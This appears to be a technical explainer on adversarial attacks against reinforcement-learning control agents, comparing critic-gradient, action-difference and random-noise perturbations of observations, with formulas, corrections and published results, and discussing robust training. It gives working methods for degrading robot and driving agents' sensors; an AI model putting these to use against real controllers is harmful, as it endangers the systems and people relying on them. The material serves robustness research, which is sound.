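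The selection cannot find a candidate off the line along u. In the worked example, the action rises by about 0.132 for every unit of distance along that line, so every distance between 0 and 1 brings it closer to 0.5. No candidate passes the test, however many the algorithm draws. The printed algorithm then has nothing to return, because it never gives the adversarial state a starting value. An implementation should initialize that state to s, so that a failed search leaves the observation unchanged. The printed step also omits the budget ε, which is one of the function's inputs and should multiply the distance.

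Pattanaik and colleagues also describe a "naive" attack that uses no gradient and would succeed in this example. It adds random noise to all the readings and applies the same test to each candidate. Half of these draws lower the action, so ten draws have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one harmful candidate.

In their experiments, the gradient attack nevertheless beat the naive one. They made that comparison on agents with discrete actions, where the attack follows the gradient of a different quantity, the probability of the worst action. This probability comes from a softmax over the Q-values, which depends only on the differences between them. Changing the observation so that all the Q-values fall equally leaves the probability unchanged, so the attack gains nothing by merely making the state look worse. The result is therefore weak evidence for the direction used against DDPG.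 In their DDPG experiments, they used the attack only in training and did not measure its strength.

### The correction

Zhang and colleagues identified the extra term in 2020 and called it a "glitch". They found their K-step formula, which omits the term, more successful, but they report this in a single sentence and don't give rewards for the two versions side by side. The case for the correction rests mainly on the chain rule, which shows that the old direction is wrong for an observation attack. Only measurements could show how much less damage the old version does to a real DDPG agent.

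Liu and colleagues also keep s in the critic to make the optimisation more stable, since a Q-function may not generalise well to unseen states. A perturbed observation can combine readings that no real walker could produce, such as a torso height that is impossible given the reported joint angles. The critic's estimate may then be badly wrong, and an attack that lowers Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) could settle on an observation that scores low only because of that error. With s held fixed, the critic still has to evaluate unusual torques, but always for a state the robot is really in.

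In 2026, Schott and colleagues built the correction into FGM_QAC with a stop-gradient. In code, the critic receives an untracked copy of x, which is treated as a constant. If the critic receives x itself, automatic differentiation returns the full gradient.

An attack with several steps has to save the true observation s before the loop starts and pass it to the critic at every step, as the K-step formula of Zhang and colleagues does. After the first step, the current observation is ŝ₁. Passing the critic an untracked copy of ŝ₁ would remove the state term but still give the critic the wrong state, so ∇ₐQ would show which torques are bad for a robot in the state that ŝ₁ describes. If the false readings show the walker leaning backwards while it is upright, the attack would look for torques that harm a robot leaning backwards, and these may not harm an upright one.

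### Critics that score only states

With PPO's critic, V(s), the program cannot freeze the state and differentiate through the action. Since V(s) = Q(s, π(s)) for a deterministic policy, the gradient of V is

∇V(s) = ∂Q/∂s + Jᵀ∇ₐQ.

An attacker who lowers V(ŝ) thus follows the same direction that Pattanaik and colleagues followed for DDPG, provided that both critics are accurate. A learned V gives only the sum, so the attacker cannot remove the state term. The calculation does not use the actor's weights, so if the actor ignored one of the readings, the attack could still use its whole perturbation budget on that reading without changing the action.

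Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on PPO agents, and they explain the mismatch themselves. A low V(ŝ) means that the action π(ŝ) leads to a poor return from ŝ, which does not make it a bad action in the true state. Their 2020 results give the average reward and its standard deviation over 50 episodes, with L∞ budgets on normalised readings:

| Task | Budget ε | No attack | Attack that lowers V(ŝ) | Change |
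|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 ± 542 | 1799 ± 935 | −43% |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 4620 ± 38 | 4589 ± 12 | −0.7% |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5271 ± 1074 | 5495 ± 119 | +4% |

The rise on Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 376 readings, is small compared with the spread between unattacked episodes, so it is weak evidence that the attack helped the agent and no evidence that it did harm. The loss on Walker2D is negligible. Other attacks within the same budgets did far more damage to all three agents, so these agents were not robust.

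Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the exception, and its loss is much too large to be due to chance. The gradient of V contains the action term, and in some states the state term may also point in a harmful direction. A robot that balances on one leg may also have little margin for wrong torques. We cannot separate these explanations using the averages. The averages show that an attack on V can cause serious harm, but anyone who relied on this attack to evaluate the Walker2D and Humanoid agents would have judged them safe.

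### When a worse state is the aim

The gradient of V is the right one for an attacker who can change the environment itself. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it in that way, in a method called EACN (environment attack based on the critic network). They compute

x′ = x − ε · ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

and then alter the simulator until its true state matches x′. One of their test problems is a four-lane highway on which a PPO agent drives among other cars and observes the positions and speeds of the nearest ones. If V falls when the car ahead is closer, EACN really moves that car closer. In the other problem, the game Flappy Bird, it shifts the obstacles up or down.

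The right gradient thus depends on what the attacker can change:

| What the attacker changes | Gradient to descend | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's observation | Jᵀ∇ₐQ | FGM_QAC |
| The action | ∇ₐQ | Myopic Action Space attack |
| The true state, which the agent then observes | ∂Q/∂s + Jᵀ∇ₐQ, or ∇V | EACN |

In their survey, Schott and colleagues describe the Myopic Action Space attack, which subtracts ε∇ₐQ from the torques after the actor has computed them. It needs no Jacobian because it bypasses the actor, but the attacker must be able to override the motors. EACN instead requires a simulator with a control for each observed quantity that the attack changes, and a mapping from each reading to its control. The mapping was one to one in the 2021 experiments, but Schott and colleagues note that it may be difficult to estimate elsewhere.

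The 2021 experiments also include an observation version, OACN (observation attack on the critic network), which gives x′ to the actor and leaves the cars where they are. For comparison, Schott and colleagues built a pair of attacks from the actor's gradient, which make the agent's preferred action less probable and all other actions more probable. They ran all four attacks on the highway, against an agent trained for a million steps without any attack. The critic's gradient did more damage than the actor's when applied to the environment, but less when applied to the observation.

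In any given state, EACN and OACN compute the same vector x′, so their difference in strength comes from whether the program applies it to the environment or to the observation. The actor's gradient also did more damage through the environment than through the observation, which explains part of that difference. The change in ranking between critic and actor is stronger evidence, and it is what one would expect if ∇V mostly describes how bad it would be to be in another state. However, the agents chose from discrete actions and had no Q-function, so the experiment did not compare OACN with an attack along Jᵀ∇ₐQ.

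The survey lists OACN among attacks that aim at long-term reward, and argues for it on the grounds that it saves compute, since one backward pass through the critic can replace a trained adversary. This argument has some experimental support for EACN. When ε was small, EACN reduced the highway agent's performance more than trained adversaries that also acted on the environment, though the trained adversaries did better when ε was large. OACN needs equally little compute, but it minimises the predicted reward from a state that the agent never enters.

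The same difference appeared when the researchers trained agents against each attack for another two million steps and tested them in traffic twice as dense. With ε = 0.05, EACN produced agents that matched or outperformed agents trained in the dense traffic itself. OACN brought no improvement, and Schott and colleagues call its effect "counterproductive". Under OACN, the agent receives observations that look dangerous while the road is still safe, so it learns to treat signs of danger as harmless. The test only measured driving in heavier traffic, so training with OACN might still help an agent whose sensors are faulty.

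## Why is the critic trained on clean observations while the actor receives perturbed ones?

An attack on a trained agent uses the critic from training, which has seen only true observations because ordinary training has no attacker. Engineers have to choose which observations to give the critic only when they attack the agent during training. Each step then has a true observation s and a perturbed observation ŝ, and the actor has to act on ŝ. In the 2026 paper that defines FGM_QAC, Schott and colleagues train the critic on a buffer of non-perturbed observations while the actor uses perturbed ones. They mention this in a single sentence and don't explain why. One can reconstruct several reasons from how the attack works, but some are much stronger than others.

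### What the algorithm stores

Schott and colleagues start from a SAC agent that has trained on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps without an attacker, and fine-tune it under attack for another 30 million. Each step of fine-tuning runs as follows:

1. From the true state s, the program computes a direction u of length 1 and a size ε.
2. The actor receives ŝ = s + εu and draws an action a.
3. The environment moves from s, not ŝ, and returns the reward r and the next state s′.
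4. The program stores s, a, ε, u, r, s′ and p, the probability that the actor gave to a at ŝ.

Both states in the record are true. The perturbed observation is not stored directly, but anyone can rebuild it from s, ε and u.

These records train a different critic from the one whose gradient FGM_QAC follows. It has the form Q(s, ε), estimates the return from s when the current attack has size ε, and helps to decide how strong the attack should be. Its target is

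y = r + γ · (average over ε′ of Q(s′, ε′)).

Each critic update uses the true next state s′ and no next action, since this critic doesn't take an action as input. The program recomputes the sizes ε′ at each update because the networks that choose them have changed since the step took place. The perturbed observation enters only through a weight on each record, π̃(a | s + εu) / p, where π̃ is a slowly trailing copy of the actor. The weight is a correction, needed because the current actor chose the action while the critic estimates values for the trailing copy. It has to use s + εu because the actor chose a from that input.

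The algorithm gives much less detail about Q(s, a), the critic that supplies the attack's direction. Its only line on the agent's own training is to improve the actor on the new transitions with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as SAC. SAC's target includes a next action, but the line doesn't specify whether the actor chooses it from s′ or ŝ′. A buffer of true observations is compatible with either choice.

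### Clean observations and clean episodes

"Clean" can describe the observations or the episodes. A clean observation is a true reading, which the program can record even while an attacker is misleading the actor and may be making the robot stumble. A clean episode has no attacker, so the robot moves as it normally would. Schott and colleagues pre-trained their critic on clean episodes. If the critic keeps learning during fine-tuning, it learns from clean observations of attacked episodes.

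What the critic predicts depends on the next action in its target. Zhang and colleagues give the equation for a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary ν. For a deterministic actor, the versions without and with an attack are

Q(s, a) = average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γQ(s′, π(s′)) ]

Q̃(s, a) = average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γQ̃(s′, π(ν(s′))) ],

with s′ drawn from p(· | s, a). Both critics take the true state, and ν appears only inside the actor. The second equation holds because a fixed actor and a fixed adversary can be merged into a single policy, π(ν(s)), which maps true states to actions like any other. If the actor or the attacker had a memory, the true state alone would no longer determine the next action, and the critic would need more inputs.

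SAC can fit either equation to either kind of episode, because it recomputes the next action from the stored s′. All four combinations exist. VALT (virtual alternative training), the version of SAC that *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* introduces, and its variants supply three of them:

| Episodes in the buffer | Next action π(s′) | Next action π(ν(s′)) |
|---|---|---|
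| Unattacked | Ordinary SAC | VALT with an unattacked buffer |
| Wholly or partly attacked | VALT with no attack in the target | VALT as proposed |

The episodes still matter because they determine which states the critic evaluates well. If the buffer contains only unattacked episodes, VALT's target accounts for an attack only at the next step, starting from states that a steady robot visits. The critic is therefore trained little on states where the robot has already been thrown off balance.

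### What the unattacked critic leaves out

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and an attack lowers that step's reward by 0.1 without changing where the robot goes. The return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 with no attack, 99.9 if only the first step is attacked, and 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 if every step is attacked. A critic trained without attacks gives 99.9 for the harmful action, because its Bellman equation computes future rewards as if the actor received true readings from the next step on. Under a constant attack, this estimate is nearly 10 too high.

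This error need not mislead the attacker. With the attacked critic, a good action is worth 1 + 0.99 · 90 = 90.1 and the harmful one 90. The difference is 0.1 under both critics, so both favour the same perturbation. They disagree when an action leads to a state in which further attacks do more damage. Suppose a third action costs nothing now but leaves the robot leaning. An actor with true readings recovers at no cost, while one under continued attack usually falls, so that the leaning state is worth only 40:

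| Action | Unattacked critic | Attacked critic |
|---|---|---|
| Good action | 100 | 90.1 |
| Costs 0.1 at once | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| Leaves the robot leaning | 100 | 40.6 |

The unattacked critic leads the attacker to the action that costs 0.1, although the lean would do far more harm.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* tests two versions of VALT on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with eight kinds of attack. When the agent's critic had learned with attacked next actions, the critic attack did the most damage in both versions. When the critic had learned with unattacked next actions, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning did more damage than the critic attack. The paper attributes this to the unattacked critic not being pessimistic enough. But the comparison covers only one task and one trained agent per setting,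 and the actors also differed because each had learned from its own critic.

### Reasons to give the critic the true state

The strongest reason to train the critic on clean observations is that, by the definition of an observation attack, the reward and next state depend on the true state s and the action a, not on the perturbed observation ŝ. Suppose the walker's torso tilts by 0.98 radians while the attacker reports 0.93. One step later, the tilt passes 1 radian and the episode ends. A critic trained on s correctly learns that a tilt of 0.98 is dangerous, while one trained on ŝ attributes the fall to a tilt of 0.93, from which the walker might have recovered.

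This would do no harm if each false reading came from only one true state, since the critic could then learn the correspondence. But several true states can lead to the same reading. Take a single reading and a budget of 0.05, so that a report of 0 may come from s = −0.05 or s = 0.05. Let the action values be

Q(−0.05, a) = −(a − 0.5)² and Q(0.05, a) = −(a + 0.5)².

If both states are equally common, a critic that receives only the report learns the average of their values, −a² − 0.25. The slope of this average at a = 0 is zero, so an attacker who differentiates it there has no direction to follow. The true slopes at that point are +1 in one state and −1 in the other, and a critic that receives s can represent both.

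Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, measure this kind of ambiguity. Their agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid, and the attacker can report the true cell or a neighbouring one, so each report is consistent with up to five cells. The agent rules out cells that contradict its earlier reports and moves, but under attack about 2.5 cells on average still remained possible. One cell is a large error on such a small map, and a walker with 17 readings and a small perturbation budget may face much less ambiguity.

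Whatever the critic is trained on, the actor must choose one action for the report 0, because it cannot tell which of the two states it is in. If its update raises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel over many records and the actor settles on a = 0, the best single action for the two states. The averaging then happens in the actor's update, and the critic still distinguishes the two states, which the attacker needs.

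Perturbed observations also go out of date. Each update to the actor or the critic changes the attack's gradient, so the same s later produces a different ŝ. In a replay buffer of a million transitions, the size used by the SAC agent of Schott and colleagues, the oldest perturbations would come from earlier versions of the actor and critic. A record of s, a, r and s′ remains correct regardless of how the action was chosen. VALT therefore stores only true states and computes new perturbations each time it draws a batch. It could not do this from old perturbed observations, because s cannot be recovered from ŝ alone.

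Even a buffer of true states becomes partly outdated as the actor changes and visits different states. Schott and colleagues warn that the critic they use to set attack size can then become inaccurate and set attacks to zero or maximum strength, so they keep training it throughout fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding adversarial states to the replay buffer makes training unstable or does little to improve robustness. This fits the argument for training the critic on clean observations, but it is weak evidence about the critic because the actor learns from the same buffer.

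Training the critic on clean observations also suits the critic attack, because FGM_QAC evaluates the critic at the true observation, which the stop-gradient holds fixed. A critic trained on perturbed observations would be evaluated on inputs unlike its training data. The effect may be small in practice, since an L2 perturbation of 0.3 spread evenly over HalfCheetah's 17 readings shifts each by only about 0.07.

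The trained robot doesn't need its critic, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have. This makes the arrangement possible but doesn't show that it works better. The arrangement also requires access to the true observation during training. This is easy in a simulator, where the program adds the perturbation itself, but a physical robot with faulty sensors has no true reading to store. Venkatesh and colleagues accordingly describe the use of true states in training as "a modeling choice".

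None of VALT's variants feeds perturbed observations to the critic, so their results are evidence about the next action and the actor's update, not the critic's input. The case for giving the critic clean observations depends mainly on the arguments above.

### Asymmetric training with a camera

Pinto and colleagues divide the inputs in a similar way for robots that see through a camera. At every step their program renders an image o from the simulator's full state s and lets the actor choose an action from o. It stores s, o, a, r, s′ and o′, along with the task's goal. The critic then trains on the states and the actor on the images. *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes out the version for DDPG, in which the critic's target is

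y = r + γQ(s′, π(o′))

and the actor learns to raise the average of Q(s, π(o)). Replacing the image o′ with the perturbed observation ν(s′) gives the attacked Bellman equation, so the attacker occupies the position of the camera.

Pinto and colleagues argue that a critic learns faster from the full state and then gives the actor better updates, and asymmetric inputs did improve learning in their simulated tasks. Much of that advantage may come from the critic's state input being smaller than the actor's image input. In their simplest task, moving a particle to a target, the state has four numbers and the image has 30,000. Under an observation attack, the clean s and the perturbed ŝ have the same number of entries, so the critic's input is no smaller than the actor's.

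Their experiments also provide little evidence about information that is really hidden from the actor. As *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out, each image gave a virtually complete, unobstructed view of the workspace. The tasks were therefore in effect fully observable. A camera also turns states into images by a fixed rule, while the attack changes with the actor's weights. The comparison shows that asymmetric training is workable, but not how much a true-state critic gains under attack.

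### Why the actor also learns from perturbed observations

VALT updates the actor's weights to raise Q(s, π(ŝ)). The actor responds to the false readings ŝ, and the critic rates that response in the true state s. The critic attack lowers this same quantity, so VALT trains the actor on the problem it will face under attack. The training program could use s for both and raise Q(s, π(s)) instead, but an actor under attack has to act on ŝ.

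*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also tried training on Ant with the attack left in the critic's target. Training collapsed, and even with no attack at test time, the average reward fell from 6,251 to 3 in one version of VALT and from 3,293 to 993 in the other. According to the paper, this is probably because the attacker uses the critic to find more and more damaging observations, while the actor never learns to handle them. The target then includes the actor's worst mistakes, so the critic's estimates keep falling.

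The same paper describes a similar failure with WocaR, a method that trains an extra critic for the worst case. When WocaR was adapted to SAC, the extra critic's target used the worst next observation within the budget, but the actor's update used only true observations. Performance declined on all four robots as the budget grew. It seems that if the target is attacked, the actor must also learn from attacked observations. Removing the attack only from the target caused no such collapse.

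### The critic that sets the size

The attack gets its direction from Q(s, a) and its size from Q(s, ε). Q(s, ε) cannot also provide the direction because it does not take an action as input, so no gradient can flow from its output back to the actor.

Schott and colleagues train two networks of the form Q(s, ε). One estimates the return when the attack keeps the same size for the rest of the episode, with the target r + γQ(s′, ε). At ε = 0 it gives the unattacked value, and at the reference maximum, 0.3 in their best-performing setting, it gives the value under a constant attack of that size. In the earlier illustration these would be 100 and 90. The program then sets a floor between them:

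floor = (1 − α) · 90 + α · 100.

The parameter α is the share of the gap that the attack must leave intact. The floor is 96 with α = 0.6, the value that worked best in the experiments.

The other network estimates the return when the attack has size ε now and follows the selection rule afterwards. The program evaluates this network at 40 sizes, starting from 0.3 and multiplying by 0.75 each time, and takes as its limit the largest size that keeps the estimate at or above the floor. It then draws the attack's size from an exponential distribution with 99 per cent of its probability below that limit, so the average attack is only about a fifth as large as the limit. Occasionally a draw exceeds the limit, up to a hard cap of 0.5, and gives the agent a very difficult observation.

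The critic that gives the attack direction could also evaluate perturbation sizes, by computing Q(s, π(s + εu)) for several values of ε. But if that critic satisfies the unattacked equation, these values include only the damage from the current step. In the illustration, they would never fall below 99.9, even for an attack that would reduce the return to 90 if it continued. The size-setting networks avoid this problem because they learn from episodes in which the attack continues. They need clean observations, but training only on episodes without an attack would teach them only the case ε = 0.

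Three lines of the printed algorithm include an action that the agent has not yet chosen. The action is probably left over from the companion algorithm for attacks on the environment's dynamics, where the attacker may respond to it. For observation attacks, the main text omits the action from the size-setting critic.

### How other methods divide the inputs

VALT introduces the attack into the critic's target gradually. In one version, the perturbation to the next observation starts as uniform noise within the budget. As training proceeds, a growing share of it comes from a two-step gradient attack on the average of SAC's two critics, until the target uses only the attack. The other version trains a separate network to produce the perturbations. Both versions score the resulting action at the true next state.

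Venkatesh and colleagues study Q-learning agents with discrete actions and no separate actor. Their method, PB-GT, uses a cautious rule to collect data under attack. For each action, the agent looks up the lowest Q-value among the states that could lie behind the observation, and it takes the action for which this value is highest. The target ignores the attack and the cautious rule:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

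with the true next state s′. An earlier method that they use for comparison, belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, puts the worst case into the target as well, by searching the possible states around the true s′.

| Method | Input for acting in training | State given to the critic | Next action in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric DDPG | Image o | s | π(o′) |
| FGM_QAC fine-tuning, direction critic | ŝ | s | Not specified |
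| FGM_QAC fine-tuning, size critics | ŝ | s | None |
| VALT | ŝ on half or all of the steps | s | π(ŝ′) |
| PB-GT | ŝ | s | Best action at s′ |

PB-GT shows that an attacker's presence during data collection does little by itself to determine what the agent learns. An attacker is active throughout fine-tuning, but PB-GT's target still leads to the optimal Q-function of the unattacked problem, provided the discount factor is below 1 and every state and action is visited often enough. This is because the attack changes which states the agent visits but not the equation that the Q-function satisfies. Under attack, the trained agents performed about as well as standard Q-learning agents.

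These agents also lack a separate actor that could protect them. After training, they receive ŝ and take the action with the highest Q(ŝ, a), so a network that learned from true states has to evaluate actions in false ones. Even perfect Q-values don't prevent the attack, because the attacker can report a state whose best action is bad in the true state. In a DDPG or SAC agent, the actor can learn to respond to perturbed observations while the critic still rates its actions in the true state.

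## How much reward does the attack remove, compared with random noise and with attacks on the actor alone?

The damage varies greatly from task to task. In a 2020 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the critic attack removed 87 per cent of one DDPG agent's reward and none of another's. It did more harm than random noise with the same perturbation budget on four of the five tasks. It did roughly as much harm as an attack that does not use the critic and only pushes the action away from its usual value.

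### Random noise with the same budget

The usual random baseline adds an independent error to each reading, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Large enough errors of any kind will disrupt a controller, so comparing the attack with this baseline shows how much of the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation.

Uniform noise obeys the same L∞ limit as a sign step but typically has a smaller L2 length. For the walker's 17 readings, that length is about 2.4ε, compared with 4.1ε for a sign step. Schott and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their L2 experiments. Their random attack, RUA, draws a vector with entries between −1 and 1 and rescales it to length ε, the same length as an FGM_QAC step.

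A random vector of the same length ε as the attack has little effect on Q. In 17 dimensions, its component along the gradient g is typically about ε/√17, or a quarter of ε, and it raises Q as often as it lowers it. The noise also changes at every time step, so its effects largely cancel over an episode, whereas the critic attack is chosen to lower Q at every step.

### Changing the action without asking whether it matters

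A harder comparison gives the attacker the actor but not the critic. Zhang and colleagues introduced such an attack, the maximal action difference attack (MAD). It looks for the ŝ within the budget that maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the agent's actions on s and on ŝ. For a deterministic DDPG actor they replace this with the squared distance

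‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖².

MAD is derived from a theorem about the SA-MDP. The theorem limits the value an agent can lose to a constant times the largest distance between its action distributions on true and false readings. If false readings barely change the actions, the agent loses little value, but the theorem does not imply that a large change in the actions removes a lot of value. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for one step, although no agent could lose more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only when the distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is below about 0.01.

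In the earlier worked example, where π(s) = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ and the best action is 0.5, the actor outputs 0.2. With an L2 budget of 0.1, MAD can move the action to 0.1, which lowers Q by 0.07, or to 0.3, which raises Q by 0.05. The two changes in action are the same size, so MAD's objective is equal for both, and the attack helps this agent half the time.

MAD also has trouble getting started. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to ŝ is

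2Jᵀ(π(ŝ) − π(s)),

with J evaluated at ŝ. At ŝ = s the two actions are equal and the gradient is zero, because the true observation gives the smallest possible difference. Zhang and colleagues get away from this point by adding Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Under an L∞ budget they then take the sign, so the first step moves each reading up or down at random. After that the action has changed, and the gradient shows how to change it further.

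Leaving out the noise can disable the attack. The pseudocode for MAD in *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that take images as input, starts from a zero perturbation and includes no random term. In exact arithmetic, it would return the original image after any number of steps. Rounding errors may move the perturbation away from zero in practice, but anyone who uses MAD as a baseline should add a random start.

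SAC's actor also computes the spread of its actions, so an attacker can increase the KL divergence without moving the mean action. Halving the spread of one torque gives a divergence of about 0.81, as much as moving the mean by 1.3 standard deviations. If the agent uses its mean action after training, changing the spread has no effect on the robot, so the squared distance between mean actions is the better objective.

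FGM_C, which Schott and colleagues use alongside FGM_QAC, avoids the zero gradient by another route. It picks a random target action a within 0.00005 of the clean action in every torque, and moves the observation in the direction that brings the actor's output closer to a:

x′ = x − ε · h / ‖h‖₂, where h = ∇ₓ‖μ(x) − a‖².

The target is so close that the step normally goes far past it. Only the target's direction matters, because normalisation discards the length of h. HalfCheetah has six torques and 17 readings, so to first order at least 11 independent directions of perturbation leave the torques unchanged. FGM_C avoids those directions and picks at random among the others. It resembles random noise without the ineffective part, and it is less thorough than MAD, which takes repeated steps to search for the readings to which the actor is most sensitive.

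### Five DDPG agents under attack

Zhang and colleagues ran random noise, the critic attack and MAD against ordinary DDPG agents on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The critic attack was their corrected version. The budgets are L∞ limits in units of each reading's standard deviation. The results are average rewards over 50 episodes, with the standard deviation between episodes:

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | MAD |
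|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1487 ± 850 | 1473 ± 795 | 187 ± 157 | 180 ± 200 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3302 ± 762 | 3086 ± 1006 | 2504 ± 1207 | 2745 ± 1073 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.37 ± 1.54 | −8.71 ± 2.42 | −24.35 ± 5.10 | −27.67 ± 5.32 |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 1870 ± 1418 | 1828 ± 1456 | 1301 ± 1229 | 1564 ± 1405 |

On Ant, the critic attack and MAD each removed close to 90 per cent of the reward, while random noise removed about 1 per cent. Each average is over 50 episodes, so its standard error is about a seventh of the standard deviation beside it. The gap between the two attacks and random noise is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point difference between the critic attack and MAD could be.

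The critic attack removed 24 per cent of the reward on Hopper and 30 per cent on Walker2D. Its lead over random noise is 2.6 standard errors on Hopper, which is fairly convincing, and 2.0 on Walker2D, which is borderline. Its lead over MAD is only about one standard error on each robot. MAD's lead over random noise is also uncertain, at 1.6 standard errors on Hopper and 0.9 on Walker2D. Random noise did not measurably reduce the reward on Ant, Hopper or Walker2D.

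Reacher, in which an arm must bring its tip to a target, is the only task where the two directed attacks clearly differ in effect. Its rewards are negative, and random noise doubled the penalty, while the critic attack multiplied it by 5.6 and MAD by 6.3. The difference between MAD and the critic attack is about three standard errors. Reacher also had by far the largest attack budget, which let each reading shift by one and a half standard deviations. This probably explains why even random noise did harm.

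The pendulum agent kept its full 1,000 points under all three, but it is not robust, because a stronger attack with the same budget reduced its score to 92.

These standard errors measure only the variation between episodes of one agent. Zhang and colleagues trained 11 DDPG agents per task and reported the one with the median reward under its strongest attack. The attacks might rank differently on another agent trained in the same way, especially on Hopper and Walker2D.

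Zhang and colleagues write that MAD usually outperforms both random noise and the critic attack. The results they cite come from PPO agents, for which the critic attack lowers V(ŝ) and so follows the wrong gradient. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) reports a large lead for MAD over the critic attack on PPO robots, but the same objection applies. On DDPG agents, which have a Q-function, MAD clearly won on one task out of five.

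### Why ignoring the critic can cost so little

MAD removes about as much reward as FGM_QAC without using any information about reward, probably because a well-trained actor leaves few ways to change the action without lowering reward. In the worked example at s = (1, 0.5), the actor already outputs the best action, 0.5, so FGM_QAC has no gradient to follow. MAD moves the action to 0.4 or 0.6, and either change lowers Q by 0.01, the most that an L2 budget of 0.1 allows. As the actor improves, ignoring value weakens MAD less often.

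MAD still doesn't account for how much each change in action lowers Q. Suppose the actor chooses the action that maximizes Q = −a₁² − 10a₂², and a₁ and a₂ are equally easy to change. Moving a₂ by 0.1 lowers Q by 0.1, ten times as much as moving a₁ by the same amount. MAD treats the two changes as equal, so if its random start makes every direction equally likely, it lowers Q on average by a little more than half of the maximum possible.

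Because the critic's estimates may be inaccurate, *SAJA* (2025) combines the two objectives, attacking teams of cooperating agents by both lowering the Q-value and rewarding a large change in the action. Across four attacks, those that changed the actions more also left the team with less reward. A gradient attack on the observations alone changed the actions less than random noise did, and removed less reward. *SAJA* interprets this pattern as support for using action difference as a heuristic when attacking well-trained agents. The evidence is limited because two of the four attacks, including *SAJA* itself, also altered the actions directly and so had more power than an observation attack.

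A large change in the action can even protect the agent. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a grid in which the best and worst routes both start with a move right from the same cell, one leading to a reward of +1 and the other to −1. An attack that always discourages the preferred action stops the agent from moving right, which keeps it from reaching the −1. The ordinary critic attack would make the same mistake, because its Q measures the value of a move when the agent acts normally afterwards, and by that measure moving right is good.

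### Agents with discrete actions

Pattanaik and colleagues measured the strength of their attacks on the cart-pole and mountain-car tasks, and used DDPG only in their training experiments. Their main targets were double deep Q-network (DDQN) agents, which have no actor and take the action with the highest Q-value. A simpler Q-learning agent built from smooth radial basis functions lost less reward under attack than the deep networks did.

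On the DDQN agents, the gradient attack did the most damage and the naive attack came second. Both beat an earlier FGSM attack that only makes the preferred action less likely, which is the experiment's nearest equivalent to MAD. The naive attack uses Q-values to choose among random candidates, so it is not a random baseline in the sense used here. The curves show that information about value helped the attacker on two small tasks, but they include no results for plain noise or for an agent with an actor.

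Qiaoben and colleagues included random noise when they attacked deep Q-networks that play Atari games. They used L2 budgets and only five episodes per result. On Qbert, the average score was 9,402 without an attack and 7,380 with random noise. It fell to between 158 and 193 under the critic attack and to between 210 and 275 under versions of MAD. A wide gap between noise and directed attacks is expected because Atari observations have more than 6,000 entries, so a random vector has almost no component along any one direction. On BeamRider, however, noise removed 57 per cent of the score, while the critic attack removed about 94 per cent and the versions of MAD between 77 and 92 per cent.

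### What the newer experiments add

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, improved the actor-only attack. Their method, DAPGD (distribution-aware projected gradient descent), maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which is large when two probability distributions overlap little. For the agent's action distributions on s and ŝ it is

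−ln ∫ √( π(a | ŝ) π(a | s) ) da.

Like MAD's objective, DAPGD's objective has zero gradient at ŝ = s, so DAPGD first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. It then takes 50 or 100 signed-gradient steps within an L∞ budget of 0.1.

Duan and colleagues tested it on simulated cars that choose a speed and a steering angle and must reach a goal, drive in a circle or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The agents had learned with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. The table gives the average reward, taking the better of 50 and 100 steps for each attack:

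| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.04 | 42.14 | 9.15 |
| PGD on sampled actions | 22.96 | 40.89 | 6.97 |
| TPGD, the strongest other attack | 20.34 | 33.75 | 6.55 |
| DAPGD | 19.97 | 33.35 | 5.38 |

DAPGD removed 23, 21 and 41 per cent of the reward. The version of PGD in the table compares one random action drawn on s with another drawn on ŝ, which adds noise to its gradient that can hide a small shift in the mean. DAPGD avoids this noise by using the whole action distribution.

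The advantage over TPGD is less impressive. Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD's reward reduction is on average 18.67 per cent larger than the best alternative's. That average comes mostly from Button, where the figure is 45 per cent, compared with 6.5 on Goal and 4.8 on Circle. The lead on Goal is smaller than the variation between their three experiments.

DAPGD, which maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, is also similar to MAD, which maximises the KL divergence. If a Gaussian actor has the same spread for every observation, the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of the KL divergence. A constant factor doesn't change sign steps, so the two attacks would follow the same path from the same starting point. In a separate test on Button, Duan and colleagues found the Bhattacharyya distance more damaging than the KL divergence, but part of that difference could come from the random starts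 or from optimisation.

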